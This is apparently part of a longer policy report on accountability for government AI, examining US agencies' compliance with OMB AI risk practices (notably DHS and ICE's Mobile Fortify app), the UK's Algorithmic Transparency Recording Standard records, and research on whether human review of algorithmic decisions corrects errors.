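By mid-December 2024, 37 agencies had reported 1,757 AI uses and rated 227 of them as rights-impacting or safety-impacting, according to OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025). MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* (2024) reports that 206 of the 227 (91%) received extensions of up to a year. For the other 21, agencies had to meet every practice by 1 December, waive the ones they could not meet, or stop using the AI. It is unclear how many waivers they granted.

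A tool needed an extension if it missed even one required practice, so an extension does not show how far behind the tool was. Agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the covered uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%, according to the CIO Council's *AI in Action*, a summary by the agencies' chief information officers. At least 161 of the 206 tools with extensions must therefore already have had an impact assessment. Independent evaluation and dealing with newly discovered risks were among the practices for which agencies most often requested more time.

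These percentages mostly reflect one department. FedScoop (2024) reports that Veterans Affairs, which runs a national hospital system, had 145 of the 227 uses. The other 36 agencies had 82 between them, so they could have done much worse than the average without lowering it much.

The December total was also incomplete. By 23 January 2025, 41 agencies had reported 2,133 uses, and the number of rights- or safety-impacting uses had risen to 351, according to OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025). The figure of 206 extensions covers only the first 227 of those 351.

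OMB replaced the 2024 rules in April 2025, before any extension had run its full year, and gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to meet all the practices or stop using the tools that fell short. A tool that missed the first deadline could therefore run for another 16 months.

### The April 2026 deadline

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply and looked at their posted inventories. The table gives the main results.

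| Agency | Reported result | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment | Whether the answers are accurate |
| Labor | Full compliance; one high-impact use, which removes personal information | Which other tools it paused or stopped |
| NASA | Safeguards in place for its one high-impact use | Monitoring and independent review, both unfinished in its inventory |
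| State | Some practices in place for two high-impact uses; a third retired | An appeal process for either remaining use |
| Energy | Both deployed high-impact uses reclassified as not high-impact | The department did not respond to FedScoop |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | A records management system reclassified as not high-impact | Some practices for its one deployed high-impact use |
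| General Services Administration | No tools stopped for non-compliance | Risk levels, which its inventory leaves out |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | No updated inventory and no response | Whether they complied |

Veterans Affairs has the best record of these agencies, and it had the most work to do. Its 90 uses include tools that help clinicians review colonoscopies and breast exams. It withdrew four tools, which suggests that the duty to stop had some effect, although a new label in a spreadsheet does not prove that hospital staff stopped using them.

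NASA's spokesperson said the proper guardrails were in place. Readers can check that assurance only against the agency's own inventory, which was less favourable. The General Services Administration's assurance is harder to check because nobody can tell which of its tools the rules cover.

The State Department's empty appeal fields are ambiguous. OMB requires an appeal only when appropriate, so the department may have decided that neither use needed one, or it may not have set one up. An entry of "not applicable" with a reason would have settled the question.

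Some agencies had nothing to comply with because they had found no high-impact uses. One was the Small Business Administration, whose inspector general disagreed with that finding because of a fraud detection model.

An agency that has not published an update may still have safeguards in place. Homeland Security had been working at reduced capacity for more than 50 days because of a partial government shutdown. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that the shutdown did not excuse the department, which had known the date for a year. Agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024.

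### Homeland Security's late update

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). In January 2026, DHS listed 205 active AI uses, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). It rated 51 as high-impact, which placed them under the safeguards, and 108 as not high-impact. The other 46 were in categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact, but DHS determined that these were not, which exempted them from the safeguards.

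These ratings determine how much the public can learn about a tool. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* reports that more than 80% of the inventory's fields on risk were empty. Of the 238 entries it counted, including inactive ones, DHS had rated 183 (77%) as not high-impact, whether or not they had been presumed high-impact. DHS did not have to apply the minimum practices to any of those 183. The ratings probably explain most of the empty fields, so the more important question is whether the ratings were right.

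The Department of Homeland Security posted its updated AI inventory in July, about three months after the deadline. It had now generally filled in the safeguard fields for its high-impact uses and had also changed several entries, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

| Tool | Change | Explanation or other detail |
|---|---|---|
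| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (CBP) | High-impact to not high-impact; completed safeguard fields erased | No reason given |
| Consular Consolidated Database, for visa screening | High-impact to not high-impact | DHS describes it as a search function whose output is not a principal basis for any decision |
| Answer Engine, for airport security screening | Raised to high-impact | Safeguards described; appeals marked not applicable |
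| License Plate Capture and Analysis (ICE) | Deployed to pilot; safeguard fields deleted | No reason given; in operation since September 2025 |
| Real-Time Language Translation Services (ICE) | Pre-deployment to deployed | In operation since June 2025 |
| Hurricane Score (ICE) | Retired | In operation since February 2019 |

The licence plate tool no longer had to follow the minimum practices once it became a pilot. A tool can return to a limited trial after months of full operation, but to tell whether this one has, readers would need to know how many officers still use it and when the trial ends.

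Hurricane Score is the closest of these to the disability tool in the invented case. It gave people living in the community during their immigration cases a score from one to five, with higher scores for those it rated more likely to abscond. ICE used it for about seven years. Valerie Wirtschafter, also of Brookings, guessed that it had not helped the agency as intended. Other agencies with similar tools would benefit from knowing whether officers had often overridden bad scores or had followed them.

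Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology asked what had been happening between April and July with tools that had no safeguards on record. DHS may have had the safeguards in April and recorded them late, or it may have run the tools without them, which OMB's memorandum did not allow unless a waiver or the pilot exemption applied. The July entries are consistent with both possibilities, but dated test reports and training records would show which is true.

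### What auditors found in the inventories

In 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the inventories of 23 civilian agencies with federal guidance and interviewed officials. It recommended that 15 of the agencies add required information to their inventories and align the data with the guidance. In all, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies.

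GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a smaller audit, found that one of the two cybersecurity uses of AI that DHS had listed was not AI. The department had no step for verifying that entries were correct.

In an early 2025 report on AI governance at DHS, the department's inspector general praised the appointment of a Chief AI Officer and the reviews of each agency's tools, but identified 20 areas for improvement, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). DHS still had no formal process for checking the data it reported, according to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI, privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts* reports that the auditors also found 13 uses of AI that the department had documented at least a year late.

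The GAO auditors' most important finding was that DHS had omitted from its public inventory 66 AI uses that were on its internal list, without a formal justification, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Some may have been sensitive enough to withhold, but because nobody had recorded a reason, the auditors could not distinguish those from tools that staff had forgotten.

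Public records lawsuits revealed that ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, while the public inventory listed only 23, Lawfare reports. The Justice Department listed 315 entries for 2025 and, unlike ICE, disclosed that it had withheld some information, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

In February 2026, GAO found that DHS's January inventory contained the required information, EconoTimes reports. In October, Rachel Levinson-Waldman and Eoghan Stafford argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that DHS and ICE had not met even the current administration's minimal transparency standards. The judgments differ partly because GAO looked for required information, while Levinson-Waldman and Stafford wanted enough detail to assess the risks of particular tools. DHS had also deleted some of its January entries by the time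 they wrote.

These audits mainly tested whether the lists were complete and accurate. To test the safeguards, an auditor would have to ask for the training records, watch officers use a tool, and compare its results with the facts of each case. Ontario's auditors did part of this when they read a supplier's test reports.

### Mobile Fortify, field by field

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that ICE agents use to identify people they meet in the field. An agent photographs someone's face, fingerprints or identity document. The app sends the images to matching systems run by CBP, which compare them with government records. ICE began using the app on 20 May 2025, and DHS rates it as high-impact.

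The table combines the January 2026 entries that FedScoop and MeriTalk reported. The last column lists what a reader would still need to know.

| Field | January 2026 | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Operator training | DHS was working to establish it | What agents already using the app had learned about false matches |
| Fail-safe | Not yet developed | What an agent must do if a match conflicts with a person's passport |
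| Appeals | No process established | How someone could correct a wrong match |
| Impact assessment | In progress; potential impacts not identified | Which groups faced the greatest risk of error |
| Independent review | In progress | Who the reviewer was and what they could see |
| Monitoring | Protocols unfinished | How often the app identified the wrong person |

These entries are good evidence that the safeguards were missing, because an agency has little reason to falsely report that it hasn't complied. They show that agents had been using the app for eight months while ICE was still working on the basic protections.

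They do not show a breach of M-25-21 in January, because the deadline was still more than two months away. The app launched less than seven weeks after OMB rescinded M-24-10, which would have required ICE to finish the impact assessment and the independent review, or get a waiver, before first use.

ICE also stated that it does not own the matching models and "did not train, test, or evaluate" them. CBP may have tested them, but a system that works well on travellers standing still in front of a camera may do worse on a photo an agent takes in the street at night of someone turning away.

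DHS changed the monitoring entry in its update dated 12 June. According to EconoTimes, the new answer is "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", with no results or error rate. This is weaker evidence than January's answer because it favours the agency that wrote it and readers can't check it. If ICE had instead reported 10,000 scans, with documents or fingerprints later contradicting 100 of the matches, readers could calculate an error rate of at least 1%, compare it between groups, and ask what happened to those 100 people.

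A "yes" in the other fields would leave similar gaps. An agency could accurately answer "yes" on training whether its agents had completed a two-day course or watched a ten-minute video. A "yes" on fail-safes would not show whether an agent may detain someone based on a match alone. Requiring a second form of identification first would protect people before any harm was done.

An appeal would come too late to prevent a wrongful arrest, though it could stop the same wrong match from causing another. The person could appeal only if they knew that an app had identified them, and OMB no longer requires agencies to tell people that AI contributed to an adverse decision.

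DHS deployed Mobile Fortify after only a privacy threshold analysis, a short form that determines whether a tool needs a full assessment. DHS policy expects a full assessment for an app that collects biometric data and location, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* notes that the inventory also does not make clear whether the department uses agents' scans to adjust the matching system.

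### Why waivers are rare

FedScoop's April survey found that most agencies did not mention waivers, and it identified one in use. The Energy Department had waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department also rated the tool as not high-impact, which would mean the tool needed no waiver.

Agencies may rarely need waivers because they can meet the practices, or because they have easier ways to avoid them. Determining that a tool is not high-impact exempts it from all the practices, without the annual certification that a waiver requires. DHS alone had 46 such determinations for active uses in January.

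DHS has since created another kind of waiver, in a September 2026 policy that lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any of the policy's requirements, including its bans on certain uses, Wilkinson reports. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that such a waiver has no expiry date and involves no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices and no notice to Congress or the public. The waiver must be consistent with government-wide policy, so on paper it cannot excuse a tool from OMB's minimum practices, but Levinson-Waldman told Wilkinson that a capable official could explain away any conflict.

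### Reclassification as correction

Some reclassifications look like ordinary corrections. The Energy Department's two were Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These are general tools for building assistants and doing office work, and tasks such as drafting an email do not normally decide anyone's rights. The EPA's records management system may be similar. Labelling such tools high-impact makes an agency spend time on assessments that protect nobody, and makes its list of risky tools less useful.

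GAO found that DHS had listed something as AI when it was not. This supports the view indirectly, since it shows that staff sometimes include too much. The upgrade of the airport screening tool also supports it indirectly. Bowman, who criticised most of the other changes, said the upgrade showed that reclassification can work.

Changing a tool's label close to a deadline is weak evidence of bad faith. An agency that must complete nine fields for every high-impact tool will examine its labels closely for the first time, whether it wants to correct them or avoid the work.

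### Reclassification as avoidance

Critics see a pattern in the tools that lose their safeguards and the agencies they belong to. Many of the 46 uses that DHS exempted in January were at ICE and CBP, and for most of them DHS argued that the tool only supported officers. DHS had also narrowed its list before the current rules existed. In 2024 it first rated 33% of its uses as rights- or safety-impacting and later reduced this to 20%, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*.

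One disputed tool is ELITE, made by the software company Palantir. It extracts addresses from records such as warrants, and ICE officers use the addresses to find people. DHS argues that the output is only address data and that officers validate each lead before acting. Tech Policy Press objects that the tool helps ICE decide which neighbourhoods to raid. Both descriptions could be accurate, because an address can be a minor detail in some cases and the reason officers knock on a particular door in others.

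Emily Froude, a research analyst at the legal group Democracy Forward, disputes the reasoning itself. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) argues that officials cannot review an AI output independently, because they have already seen it and it affects what they do next. This goes too far as a general rule. If any influence made an output a principal basis for a decision, nearly every tool whose output an official reads would be high-impact, and the word "principal" would be redundant.

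Froude's example is more convincing than her rule. CBP's Autonomous Surveillance Towers scan the border with cameras, assess whether a moving object is probably a person, and alert agents. DHS rates the towers as not high-impact, reasoning that the AI only tells agents when something it was trained to recognise is in view. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. Agents may use their own judgment once they arrive, but they have no independent way to notice places where the system sent no alert.

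CBP's downgrade of its traveller identity tool is suspicious for another reason. The agency had already filled in the safeguard fields, so the downgrade would have saved little of the initial work. But it ended the duty to keep monitoring the tool and to offer appeals, and because CBP erased the entries, the public can no longer check its earlier answers.

### Telling the two apart

Neither reading has to be true of every tool, and the labels alone cannot settle any single case. These kinds of evidence could.

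| Evidence | Points to correction | Points to avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | They describe how staff use this tool's output | None, or the same sentence for many tools |
| Safeguards before the change | Complete, or clearly irrelevant to the tool | Unfinished as the deadline approached |
| Other changes in the same review | Some tools move up and some move down | Nearly all move down |
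| Case records | Officers justify decisions from other evidence and sometimes reject the output | Officers act on almost every output without other evidence |
| After the change | The agency keeps testing the tool and publishing results | Testing stops and the entries disappear |

Case records are the most useful of these because they show what officers do, which the principal-basis test depends on, but they are also the hardest to get. An auditor could test the reason DHS gave for downgrading the visa database by taking 200 visa refusals that followed a search, removing the search results from the files, and asking experienced officers whether the remaining evidence supports each refusal. If it nearly always does, the department's label is probably right.

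The auditor would need the dispatch logs to tell whether the surveillance towers' alerts are a principal basis for where CBP sends agents. If agents often look at the image and decide not to go, or find people through patrols and other sensors, the alerts are one input among several. If almost every dispatch follows an alert, the alerts are a principal basis, even though a person makes the decision each time.

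## How far have UK public bodies complied?

According to the Government Digital Service, UK government departments have published an Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) record for every in-scope tool they had identified by March 2025. This is progress, since the public repository held only about six records in May 2024. But departments drew up their own lists of tools, and outsiders cannot see how many they missed or withheld. Public bodies also write their own records, and no outside body is responsible for checking them.

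### From about six records to 155

The standard was voluntary until February 2024, and few bodies used it. Sanchez-Graells' *Tech fixes for procurement problems*, a legal scholar's commentary, covers the first four records, from June and July 2022. One described a tool that suggests related pages to visitors on GOV.UK, the government's website. The number of records reached six after trials with central departments, police forces and regulators, according to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI). The Open Government Partnership's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability (UK0100)* rated the UK's 2021–2023 commitment on algorithmic transparency as low in ambition and found no notable early results.

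Little changed for most of the first year that the standard was mandatory. *How is AI being used in UK government*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, mentions only two new records in 2024 before November. That month Peter Kyle, then the secretary of state for science and technology, told the Guardian that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough the need to be transparent" about its algorithms.

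In March 2024 the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, reported a survey in which 37% of 87 government bodies, or about 32, said they had deployed AI. The repository held about six records at the time. Some of the bodies' tools would not have needed a record, but probably far too few to explain the difference.

On 17 December 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which oversees the standard, announced a batch of new records. They covered tools such as a Treasury system for sorting correspondence, a pension calculator, an AI lesson assistant for teachers and Network Rail's digital assistant (DSIT, 2024). By January 2025 there were 33 records, according to *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine public spending. Most of the 33 were therefore no more than about two months old. The committee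 concluded that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk.

Several sources give later counts. Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025) reproduces ministers' written answers to MPs. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, gives the total for April 2026. Das and Guha (2026) counted the UK's records in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*. Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* describes an independent project that collected every record it could find on GOV.UK. The highest figure comes from *Document type*, a GOV.UK technical page that shows the number of record pages in the site's search index.

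| Date | Records | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 33 | Public Accounts Committee |
| May 2025 | 59 | Government Digital Service |
| July 2025 | Over 70 | Parallel Parliament |
| November 2025 | "Over 36" | Parallel Parliament |
| April 2026 | 125 | *Designing transparency for government AI* |
| Mid-2026 | 133 | Das and Guha |
| Undated | 136 | Tesseract |
| Undated | 155 | *Document type* |

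The figure of 155 is probably the most recent, because the total has risen steadily. But on 28 November 2025 a minister gave Parliament a figure of "over 36", four months after another minister had said "over 70". The later answer was literally true but badly out of date, perhaps because officials had reused an old briefing.

The total is a poor measure of compliance because it includes records that nobody had to publish. In the months before May 2025, 10 of the new records came from devolved administrations and local government, which the mandate does not cover. Departments have also recorded tools that probably fell outside it. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a DSIT chatbot that answers human resources questions from the department's own staff. Such records can make the repository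 look more complete than it is. A better measure would be the share of in-scope tools that have a record, but the government has apparently not published how many tools are in scope.

### What the government achieved by the end of 2025

The government committed to publishing records by the end of 2025 for all in-scope tools that departments had identified as of March that year. The Government Digital Service lists this as done. The commitment left out four groups of tools, however, so the Service's claim that the records give "a full picture of how data and algorithms are used in central government services" is overstated.

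| Left out | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Tools used by arm's-length bodies | The standard is mandatory for those that serve the public, and they run many frontline services. |
| Tools that departments adopted or identified after March 2025 | Departments have been adopting generative AI quickly since then. |
| Tools that departments withheld under an exemption | Outsiders cannot tell how many there are. |
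| Tools that departments never identified | A department that overlooks a tool will not know that its record is missing. |

The first gap may be closing. In July 2025, the Government Digital Service started a campaign to help public bodies list their tools and write records. Some bodies had already published records, including the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), whose record on garage inspections appears earlier.

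The last gap, between the tools an organisation uses and those it identifies, is the hardest to measure. Each organisation had to map its own tools, decide which were in scope and then write the records. A department that identified two tools and published two records would meet the commitment in full, even if it used ten. The Government Digital Service could help outsiders judge this gap by publishing how many tools each department listed and how many it ruled out of scope.

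The 136 records in Tesseract's figures came from 73 bodies, an average of fewer than two each. DSIT and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the benefits system, had the most, with six each. The Home Office, which handles visas, asylum and border control, is not among the six bodies with the most records, so it had at most five. The DWP and the Home Office both make many decisions about individuals, so they are good places to look for missing records, although their low counts do not prove a breach because one record can cover a very large system.

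Another rough test comes from Das and Guha, who compared the 133 UK records with 135 UK entries in Public Sector Tech Watch, an EU-backed catalogue of technology in public services. They used a program to find possible matches from names, organisations, web addresses, dates and descriptions, then checked each one by hand and confirmed only six. By contrast, 48 of the catalogue's 65 Norwegian entries also appeared in Norway's national inventory.

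The other 129 UK entries did not necessarily need records. The catalogue may include tools in councils, hospitals or police forces, which are outside the mandate, and projects that ended years ago. The researchers also warn that they may have missed matches where two sources described the same system differently. One could test compliance by checking each entry against the UK's scope policy and asking the responsible department about any that appear to need a record.

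### Tools that outsiders disclosed first

Campaigners with no power to demand answers found far more government tools than departments had disclosed. In February 2023, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, launched a database of 41 tools that made or informed decisions in areas such as policing, benefits and immigration. By October it had 55, according to the charity's *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023), while the official repository had fewer than ten. Departments were not breaking the standard at the time, because publication was still voluntary.

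*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing from the campaign organisation Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, describes two Home Office tools built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. One summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, and the other searches policy documents to answer caseworkers' questions about conditions in applicants' home countries. The Home Office fully rolled out the search tool in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026. Neither had an ATRS record in June 2026, which raises a question about the Home Office's compliance.

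Both tools seem to need one, because the mandate covers any tool, even in a pilot, that meaningfully assists an official's decision. A summary of someone's asylum interview very likely does that.

The government had published an evaluation of the trials, and its AI Knowledge Hub, a website where departments share examples, had a page on each tool. The Home Office is therefore unlikely to have withheld the records to hide the tools' existence. It may have judged the tools out of scope, treated them as falling after the March 2025 cut-off, or not finished the records. The government could announce that it had met its 2025 commitment even though neither tool had a record.

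Campaigners and MPs had to use freedom of information requests and parliamentary questions to obtain much of what an ATRS record would normally contain. The table lists the briefing's findings beside the fields they belong in.

| ATRS field | What the briefing reports |
|---|---|
| Human decisions and review | Caseworkers do not have to check the output against the original documents. |
| Required training | The minister cited a general AI course, without details of its content or length. |
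| Model performance | In the pilot, 9% of interview summaries were too flawed to use. |
| Impact assessments | The Home Office has published none for either tool. |
| Appeals and review | Applicants are not told about the tools and cannot correct a summary. |

Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and has published a legal opinion that they are probably unlawful, so it is not a neutral source. But the 9% figure comes from the government's own evaluation. If a record had included that figure, an asylum lawyer would have known to ask whether a caseworker had relied on a summary, and to compare the summary with the interview transcript.

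### How good the records are

No published study appears to have coded the records' answers on human review, appeals and performance. The two recent academic studies of the repository address other questions, but each gives some evidence on quality.

Das and Guha found that average completion was 100% for the six UK records that matched the EU catalogue and 99.6% for the rest, compared with 54.9% for the US inventory, which asks for much more. The UK figures probably cover only the basic details in the repository's listings, such as the tool's name, organisation and stage of development, and not the long answers in the records themselves. That would explain why the study lists the United States as the only country whose inventory has a field for appeals, although the ATRS template has one too.

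Even a count of the long answers would need care, because a completed entry may be only "N/A", like DVSA's for model performance. A useful study would separate an answer with a figure from an answer without one, and both from a field that the body had marked as not applicable. It could also record whether:

- officials see the original evidence or only the tool's output;
- officials can override the tool, and how often they do;
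- the body has measured errors, and on what sample;
- people affected by a decision have a way to challenge it.

Two researchers could probably do this for all of the roughly 155 records in a few weeks. The results would show how much public bodies disclose about human review, but not whether those disclosures are accurate.

Pi and colleagues, who compared the UK standard with China's compulsory registration of algorithms, describe the UK's records as self-declared, without outside review or verification. Some records may link to an independent evaluation, but the standard does not require one. A senior official in each body is responsible for keeping its records accurate, complete and up to date. Anyone can read a record and complain about it, but a body that leaves out a tool or gives a misleading answer faces no formal penalty.

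The researchers found one record that had gone out of date after publication. In 2022, Hampshire and Thames Valley Police published a record on DARAT, a tool intended to help officers grade the risk of further domestic abuse. The record was detailed in some respects, listing 46 risk factors, but it had no impact assessment. The police said they would provide one before they put the tool into use. As of 2025 they had not updated the record, and readers could learn that the tool was on hold only from other sources, including a report by Amnesty International UK.

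The DARAT record was voluntary because the mandate does not cover the police. But the rules on updating records have the same weakness for departments. A body must update a record after a "substantive" change, such as moving from a pilot to full use or adding a new dataset. Each body decides what counts as substantive and has no fixed deadline for updating the record. In China, by comparison, a company must report changes within ten working days. The UK repository could therefore contain records of tools that have changed or been abandoned, and readers would have no easy way to tell which.

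According to Pi and colleagues, a House of Lords committee said in 2022 that keeping a register reliable would take regular reviews of the entries and some form of penalty for missing or incomplete ones. Penalties might lead bodies to disclose less, especially those that publish voluntarily. Spot checks would carry less of that risk. An auditor could choose 20 records a year, ask each body for the evidence behind its answers on human review and performance, and publish the results.

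### Whether the records increase trust

Public trust is one of the standard's main aims, and the government had early evidence that records would have only a small effect on it. *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, BritainThinks research that informed the standard's design, concluded that publishing information about algorithms might slightly increase public understanding and trust, and that very few people would take an active interest. Participants wanted as much information as possible made available, but expected experts such as journalists and researchers to read it for them.

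The Government Digital Service says it analysed published records to determine how well they increase public understanding of, and trust in, the government's use of algorithmic tools. It lists this evaluation as completed in March 2026 and says the work produced insights for future reporting, but it has apparently not published the method, the number of records analysed or the results.

The short description raises a doubt about the method, because analysing records can show whether they are complete and easy to read, but measuring trust requires asking people. The Government Digital Service could show one group a record about a benefits tool and another group no record, then ask both who makes the final decision and how a claimant could challenge it. If the first group did no better, the record would have failed to explain these basics.

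A record should help people to trust reliable tools and question unreliable ones. Someone who reads that 9% of a tool's summaries were unusable in a trial might reasonably trust the tool less. An evaluation that counted only increases in trust would therefore reward departments for leaving out bad news.

A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *DSIT sets terms for government transparency in use of AI* argued that the records can support public trust only if the process behind them is transparent and effectively enforced. The critic cited the government's own research, in which only four in ten people trusted the government to be transparent about its use of data.

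### The government's reasons for delay and secrecy

The government has mostly attributed the slow start to timing. When the Guardian asked about the missing records in November 2024, DSIT said that a number were due shortly. Computer Weekly's *DSIT permanent secretary says more AI transparency needed* reported that Sarah Munby, the department's permanent secretary, told MPs in January 2025 that "there's more to do on transparency". DSIT agreed with the committee that there should be more records and said it expected the faster pace of publication to continue, which it did.

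Some delay was built into the plan, which phased the rollout from March 2024. Each organisation also had to find its tools before it could describe them, which is probably the slow part in a large department because different teams buy and build software separately. Writing a record then takes only a few hours. The Government Digital Service also found that teams needed clearer guidance, and in May 2025 it released a simpler template that works better for language models and ready-made products.

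These practical reasons do not fully explain why so few records appeared between February and November 2024. Kyle's explanation was that public bodies had not taken transparency seriously enough. The timing supports him, because the large December batch came within weeks of his interview and the press coverage. Pressure from central government seems to have got public bodies to publish records when the mandate alone had not.

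Central approval of digital spending is still a fairly weak control on transparency. According to the UK government, departments seeking approval can meet the transparency commitment by showing how they plan to publish a record. This makes sense for a tool that does not exist yet, but the record may never be published unless someone checks again at launch.

The government gives different reasons for withholding information permanently. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* warns that publication could endanger health and safety, hinder law enforcement, damage a company's commercial interests or help people "game" a process. DSIT is also studying how to balance openness with protection against cyberattacks.

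Gaming is a real risk for some tools. If a tax authority published the exact pattern that triggers a fraud check, dishonest taxpayers could avoid it. The case for secrecy is weaker in the hypothetical disability claim, in which a gap in treatment lowered the claimant's score. If this rule were public, a few people might book unnecessary appointments, but honest claimants would know to explain any gap. A department can often deal with both concerns by naming the main factors and withholding the exact weights.

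Exemptions also make it impossible to calculate a compliance rate, because a missing record may be either a lawful exemption or a failure to publish. The government could solve much of this problem by publishing an annual total of the in-scope tools exempted across all departments, which would be of almost no use to an attacker or a fraudster. With that total and the number of tools that departments had identified, Parliament could calculate how many records were still missing.

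## Does human review correct the system's errors?

Human reviewers correct some of a system's errors, miss others and add their own. Most experiments have found that review does not reliably improve decisions. But it can help, as at a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania, where staff were less likely to follow their tool's scores when the scores were wrong. An agency can show that a person reviewed every case without knowing whether the reviews improved its decisions.

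### Why an override rate proves little

Suppose a benefits tool recommends granting or refusing each of 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. An officer reviews them all and overrides 50. The override rate matches the error rate, which looks reassuring, but any of these officers could have produced it:

| Officer | Wrong recommendations overridden | Correct recommendations overridden | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
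| Finds every error | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Is right half the time | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Picks claims at random (average result) | 2.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
| Overrides only correct recommendations | 0 | 50 | 100 |

Overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. An officer who chose which claims to override at random would be right 5% of the time, so an officer has to be right ten times as often as that to avoid adding errors.

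The break-even point moves if one kind of error does more harm than the other. If wrongly refusing a disabled claimant is three times as bad as paying someone who is not eligible, overturning a refusal is worthwhile whenever it is more than 25% likely to be wrong. Officers therefore need to know which errors their agency most wants to avoid.

To find out whether review works, an agency needs both the log of overrides that Canada proposed and the right answers for a sample of claims, taken from a blind recheck of the original documents. It could then calculate what share of the system's errors its officers caught and what share of their overrides were right. In some fields, nobody learns the right answer. For example, a child welfare office that decides not to investigate a report may never find out whether the child was in danger.

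How many errors human review corrects also depends on which cases officers see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which studied AI assurance in public services but did not test reviewers, makes this point about oversight in general. If the disability tool granted every claim that scored 30 or more and sent the rest to officers, they would never see the benefits it granted by mistake, so even perfect officers could not correct them.

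### Green's argument against relying on human review

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that governments should stop treating human review as the main protection against faulty algorithms. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 (including the 2021 text of Canada's directive) stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

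Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. Restrictions on solely automated decisions do not cover most of the disputed tools, because an official already makes the final decision, and an agency can avoid the restrictions by adding a nominal reviewer. Giving officials discretion helps only if they can tell good outputs from bad ones, and in most of the studies he cites, they could not.

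He finds that policies on "meaningful" input usually call for a reviewer who can override the system, understands it and considers all the relevant information. But judges can already override risk scores, and often do so harmfully. Explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

Human review is difficult partly because an agency adopts a tool that predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to check the tool's predictions. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. It can be harder for staff to judge whether a prediction is sound than to make one themselves.

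Green's other main objection is that requiring human review makes faulty tools look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a score for the risk of reoffending when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a tool meant to improve sentences has to change some of them, so a tool that isn't allowed to change any serves no purpose. OPM's exemption for hiring tools similarly requires that the official would reach the same result from the documents. This condition makes more sense in hiring, because a tool that doesn't change the result can still save time by finding the right page.

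Human review can also shift blame for a system's errors onto the people who use it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed careless investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the people who chose the system more responsible than the officers who used it.

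*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) raises a related concern about Avola, a decision-support tool. According to Avola's entry in a public algorithm register, caseworkers have the final say. The paper calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", because caseworkers may see the output as neutral and accept it. This criticism is an argument about the register entry, not a measurement of what caseworkers do.

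### Green's alternative

Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency must justify a tool before using it. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be banned outright. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is, given what is at stake.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
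|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy tool** | People decide, with the tool's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| **More trustworthy tool** | The tool makes most or all decisions | People decide, with the tool's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

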